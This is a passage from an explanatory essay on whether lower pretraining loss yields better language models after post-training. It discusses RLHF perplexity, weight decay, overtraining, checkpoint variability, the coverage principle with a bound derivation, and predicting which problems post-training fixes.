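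A model can have a lower loss than people and be far less capable. Ada, for example, could not hold a sensible conversation for long or write a working program of any size. People rarely need to estimate how often a stranger will write "however" rather than "but", while a language model improves at this over billions of tokens. The model's small advantages on common words can outweigh a large disadvantage on the few tokens that require understanding.

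This result undermines any forecast that treats a human score on next-token prediction as the point at which models will reach human ability. It doesn't refute the Direct Approach, which compares a model with people as writers. A person may be bad at predicting what a scientist will write next and still write a good paper. An excess loss of zero means the model's probabilities match those of the writers, which is a far stricter standard than predicting the text as well as a human reader.

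## Does lower pretraining loss give a better model after post-training?

Developers usually choose pretraining settings by the base model's loss, even though most people use post-trained models. They assume that the base model with the lowest loss will also be the best after post-training.

We can't answer this question by measuring the post-trained model's loss, because pretraining rewards matching the probabilities of the text, while post-training rewards good answers. Suppose writers continue an argument with "thus" 60% of the time and "so" 40%. A base model with exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.67 nats on that word. If post-training shifts them to 95% and 5%, the loss rises to 1.23 nats, even though the model's arguments are no worse.

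### Loss after post-training

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this change by comparing Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. The RLHF models had consistently higher perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models came out, and conversations with chat assistants. The result for the conversations is the most surprising, because RLHF prepares models for similar conversations. Training both versions further on each collection did not remove the difference.

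The RLHF models were better than the base models at predicting their own writing, giving their most likely token a probability of nearly 90% on average, compared with well below 70% for the base models. Their answers also followed a fixed outline. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common string of ten words or so appeared about 60 times on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs this predictability to write a long, coherent answer because it has to predict roughly how the answer will continue, whereas predicting other people's text well requires allowing for every way it might continue. This trade-off is a conjecture. Overconfidence also explains only part of the higher loss, since on human text the RLHF models spread small probabilities over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

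Post-training also raises the loss on records of human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, though the average differences were small (d between 0.07 and 0.14). Newer Qwen base models predicted people's responses better than older ones did, and they also had a larger lead over their instruction-tuned versions.

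Such measurements require the model's probability for every token of a given text, so outsiders can't repeat them on every model. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public parameters, but for a closed model they depend on what the developer's interface returns. The interface isn't enough if it returns only the model's answers, or those answers with probabilities for a few leading candidates at each token the model writes. The experiments below therefore use models with public parameters or models that the researchers trained themselves, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the largest commercial systems.

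### Weight decay and later adaptability

The best-documented conflict between loss and later performance comes from weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. After the usual update, the optimiser subtracts γ × λ × θ from each parameter θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With λ = 0.1, a common default, and γ = 0.0004, this subtracts 0.004% of the parameter's value per step.

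Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained groups of models that differed only in weight decay, then fine-tuned each model on example answers for twelve tasks, including six that require written reasoning. The table gives the best of the values they tried for each group.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
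|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 type, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 nats. The 0.1 model had the lowest loss but did noticeably worse than both of the others after fine-tuning. The largest difference in loss, 0.098 nats, is about twice the difference the original Chinchilla formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a developer selecting by loss would have had no doubt about choosing the 0.1 model.

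This is compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' earlier finding that weight decay hardly matters, because they tried no value above 0.1 and did not train the models further.

Han and colleagues looked for differences inside the networks that might explain the effect. With higher weight decay, a linear classifier could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the network's internal state. Some of the matrices that control attention became simpler, and the gap between training loss and validation loss shrank. Fine-tuning may therefore start from better organised information. These three changes correlate with the improvement, but nobody has shown that any of them causes it.

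Within the groups, which had at most ten models each, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, so loss remains useful for rejecting bad settings. In the group with the largest models, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the conflict persists at scale. Han and colleagues expect that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may outweigh the gain in adaptability.

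### Overtraining

Training on more text is the most common way to lower the loss of a model of fixed size. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this can make the model worse after post-training. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the parameters becoming more sensitive to any kind of change as pretraining continues.

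A simple approximation shows how sensitivity could matter. Suppose a base model is near a minimum of its pretraining loss, and fine-tuning moves its parameters by a small vector δ. Then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that came up earlier. If one of two models with equal loss has twice the curvature in the direction of δ, the same fine-tuning does twice as much damage to its predictions. The pretraining loss before fine-tuning doesn't include this curvature.

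If this explanation is right, flatter base models should keep more of their abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests three ways of reaching flatter regions: an optimiser designed to find them, larger learning rates, and a shorter final phase in which the learning rate falls. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods improved results after post-training and reduced forgetting by up to 80%. Briefly training an existing OLMo-2-1B checkpoint with the special optimiser reduced forgetting by 31% after later training on mathematics. These results fit Liu and colleagues' argument that flatness distinguishes networks with equal loss.

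Longer pretraining doesn't always do harm. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints on one set of assistant conversations. Later checkpoints had steadily lower loss on new conversations from that set, but loss on a different set levelled off or got slightly worse. Chat models made from late checkpoints won nearly 50% of direct answer comparisons against the one made from the final checkpoint, so the extra pretraining brought little benefit for chat but no clear decline.

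The OLMo-1B result also comes from an extreme case. Even 2.3 trillion tokens is roughly a hundred times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla received. Developers often train small models that long because they cost less to run, so they do face this risk, but a much larger model trained on 3 trillion tokens would not necessarily have the same problem.

### Sudden changes during pretraining

Even within one training run, a later checkpoint with slightly lower loss can be a worse starting point for post-training, for reasons unrelated to a gradual rise in sensitivity. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints on simple questions where a superficial pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern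 answers 4.

On one test, OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on other tests of this kind showed similar jumps, while the pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable. The jumps also appeared in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so strict scoring did not cause them. One more training step hardly changed a checkpoint's behaviour, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

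Wen and colleagues hypothesize that general and superficial methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training may decide which wins. A checkpoint that did well on one data set often did badly on another, so a single test can't identify a good checkpoint. They therefore picked two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly on most, and gave both the same further training.

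After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. Random guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25%, so the earlier checkpoint was more than twice as far above chance. After general post-training, it was also more robust to attacks in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53% against 21%). It also did better than the run's final checkpoint. According to the original Chinchilla formula, the later checkpoint's extra 0.4 trillion tokens should make its loss slightly lower, by about 0.003 nats.

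The comparison uses two checkpoints chosen for their contrast, and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so part of the 6.5-point gap may be chance. The comparison still shows that the small tests contained information about later training that the loss curve did not.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained six branches from one partly trained checkpoint. The branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what came before. All six then received the same fine-tuning on example answers, after which their scores on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability were within about one point of each other. But their results differed widely after the next stage of identical training, both when it used pairs of better and worse answers and when it used reinforcement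 learning with checkable answers.

A model's scores after the first stage of post-training are therefore not always enough to predict its performance after the second. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* also reports cases where a reasoning model with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning did substantially worse after reinforcement learning.

### Headroom and solution density

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how they judged checkpoints from a large training run when they could afford only one. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token, on 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. They wanted a base model with headroom, their term for how much post-training can improve it. They found that the base checkpoints' ranking by benchmark score changed after post-training.

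One team gave checkpoints a very small amount of fine-tuning and measured how fast each one improved. The team also estimated the best each checkpoint could do from its highest score under several test procedures. Some stretches of training that didn't seem to improve base benchmark scores still improved the scores after fine-tuning. They also warn that developers can raise a base model's scores in ways that make later training less effective, for example by adding example answers to the pretraining data too early. This evidence concerns benchmark scores, not loss, but a developer could lower the loss on question-and-answer text in the same way.

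Post-training changed rankings less when the models clearly differed in quality. SII and Xinxu AI fine-tuned their model and three other open models on the same data, and theirs ranked second of the four both before and after.

A more direct way to describe adaptability is by how many better models lie close to the base model. Solution density measures this as the share of small random changes to all of a network's parameters that improve its performance on a task. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that this share is negligible in small models but substantial in large, well-pretrained ones. In the large models, a very crude form of post-training was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods. It tries many random changes, keeps those that score best and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. Larger models usually also have lower loss, so comparing them with small ones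 can't show whether solution density provides information that the loss doesn't.

Loss on suitable text can also predict how models rank after post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) measures the loss of three base models on the decisive actions in records of coding agents at work, then fine-tunes all three in the same way. The last column shows results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

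| Base model | Loss on decisive actions (bits per byte) | Pass@32 from a partial record | SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 46.9% | 61.2% |

Lower loss went with better results, as it did when Patel and colleagues weighted the tokens of expert solutions. But with three models, a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The models also differed greatly in ability, unlike the OLMo-2 variants trained with different weight decay.

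### The coverage profile

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the group that forecast benchmark scores from pretraining loss) try to explain what post-training needs from a base model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers among those it writes itself, so it has nothing to reward if the model never writes a correct solution to a problem. Best-of-N is a simpler method with the same limitation. The model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. If the checker always recognises a correct answer, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of the N answers is correct.

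For a question x, let p(y|x) be the probability of a whole response y in the data and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov(N) = probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

when the response y comes from the data. If Cov(100) is 3%, then 3% of the responses in the data have at most a hundredth of their proper probability in the model. Lower values are better. Someone sampling from the model would need about a hundred times as many attempts to find one of those responses as someone sampling from the data.

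The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the coverage profile both describe the distribution of X = ln[p(y|x)/q(y|x)], the logarithm of the ratio, over the responses in the data. The divergence is the mean of X, and it equals the excess loss on whole responses. The coverage profile is the upper tail, the share of responses for which X is at least ln N. One model can have a lower mean than another but a larger upper tail, as in this invented example.

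| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the responses in the data | 61% of the proper value for every response | The proper value for 95% of responses, a thousandth of it for 5% |
| Divergence (nats) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cov(100) | 0% | 5% |

Model B has the lower loss, but if the correct solutions to a hard problem are among the 5% that B neglects, a hundred samples from B will probably contain none of them. Finding one with model A would take less than twice as many samples as sampling from the data distribution would.

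### From divergence to coverage

A low divergence does limit how bad the tail can be. The limit follows in four steps:

1. For every number X, the expression X − 1 + e^(−X) is at least zero.
2. Its mean over the responses in the data is at most the divergence, because e^(−X) is q/p, and the mean of q/p can't exceed 1.
3. Wherever X is at least ln N, the expression is at least ln N − 1.
4. The share of such responses times (ln N − 1) therefore can't exceed the divergence.

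For N greater than e, this gives the bound

Cov(N) ≤ divergence / (ln N − 1)

For model B and N = 100, the bound is 9.6% and the true value is 5%. If we solve the bound for N, we find that N = e^(1 + divergence/ε) samples guarantee a tail of at most ε.

This guarantee becomes useless for long answers. The divergence on a whole response is the sum of the divergences on its tokens, so it generally grows with length even if the average per token stays the same. Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token and we want a tail of at most 10%. A 20-token answer has a divergence of 0.2 nats, for which the formula gives 20 samples. A 2,000-token solution has a divergence of 20 nats, for which the formula gives about 10^87 samples.

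The divergence itself can grow with length, so the growth is not just a weakness of the calculation. Chen and colleagues construct a simple one-parameter family of models in which training on n examples of H tokens each leaves a divergence of at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. Yet post-training works on long solutions, so coverage must often be much better than the bound suggests.

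A biased coin illustrates the reason. Suppose it lands heads once in a thousand tosses on average, and a model learns its probabilities from 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that none of them lands heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.1%, because the missed outcome makes up only 0.1% of the data. An extreme error on a rare response can therefore greatly increase the mean while hardly changing the share of responses in the tail.

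Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that minimize log-loss on their training data. With more data, the coverage profile improves faster than the divergence and without the same dependence on length, and it improves faster still for larger N. They call this the coverage principle. The proof assumes that some model of the type being trained could match the data exactly, which is doubtful for real text. Post-training also needs the data to contain good responses. If 10% of the data's responses to a question are correct and 1% of all responses are in the tail, the tail could contain a tenth of the correct ones.

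### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

Training lowers the mean but does not guarantee that the tail shrinks at every step. Chen and colleagues trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task for which they knew the exact probabilities. The divergence fell throughout training, but at some values of N coverage improved and then worsened. Across checkpoints, the divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small N. For large N, the coverage profile predicted it better, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did not have the best pass@N.

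In the same task, the final divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problems, while the final coverage did not depend on length.

Researchers can't measure the coverage profile on real text, because it depends on the ratio p/q for each response, and p is unknown. They can't measure the divergence either, but they can use differences in loss to compare models by divergence, which doesn't work for coverage. In distillation, p is known, because a student network learns from responses written by a teacher network whose probabilities researchers can read off.

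Chen and colleagues therefore propose substitutes that can be estimated, including a tournament among candidate checkpoints. In the graph task, checkpoints chosen by the tournament had higher pass@N than those chosen for lowest divergence. For problems with checkable answers, one can also measure pass@N directly, though this takes many samples per problem.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared checkpoints of robot-control networks before and after reinforcement learning. Among checkpoints with similar success rates on a single attempt, those more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts did better after reinforcement learning, and an earlier checkpoint chosen on this basis beat the final one. The chance of succeeding at least once fell later in training, when the networks were overfitting to a finite set of demonstrations. Language models are usually trained on far more varied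 data, so the effect may be weaker for them.

### Which problems post-training fixes

Coverage concerns a model's chances of success across a whole distribution of problems. Predicting which particular problems the model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs that started from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The second had already been trained on another model's long solutions, so it isn't strictly a base model.

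Duan studied competition mathematics problems that the starting model solved occasionally, but in fewer than 10% of attempts. The aim was to predict each problem's gain, the rise in its pass rate after post-training. Gains vary by chance between runs, so Duan first estimated how accurate any prediction could be. He split each starting model's runs into halves and calculated the correlation r, across problems, between the halves' average gains. The average over all runs then has reliability R = 2r/(1 + r), and no signal available before training should correlate with that average by more than √R. This ceiling was about 0.9, so runs by different groups using different methods mostly improved on the same problems. Between the two starting models, however, the gains correlated at only 0.25.

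The next table shows how several signals correlate with the average gain. The log-probabilities are those the starting model assigned to correct solutions written by a larger model.

| Signal available before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token (extremes removed) | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Total log-probability of the solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
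| Log-probability of the least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The average per token, which is closest to the usual answer loss, predicted gains less well than the total or the single least likely token. We would expect this if a few difficult steps decide whether a model can reach a solution, although the total also reflects the solution's length. The best signals or combinations explained only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in gains. They did about twice as well at predicting final accuracy, because a model that was good before post-training tends to be good afterwards.

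An existing post-trained model predicted the gains from post-training better than the starting model did. Duan held out one run at a time and predicted its gains from those of a single checkpoint that another group had trained from the same starting model. The correlations averaged 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model. The checkpoint was the better predictor in 17 of the 18 cases.

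Part of this advantage came from how Duan calculated the gains. Both the checkpoint's gain and the new run's gain subtract the same estimate of the starting pass rate, so an error in that estimate moves both in the same direction. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, a smaller lead over the best signal's 0.28 and 0.16.

The method requires that someone has already post-trained the same base model, so it can't help a developer choose between two new base models. It also leaves out problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, where post-training would have to add an ability that sampling did not reveal.
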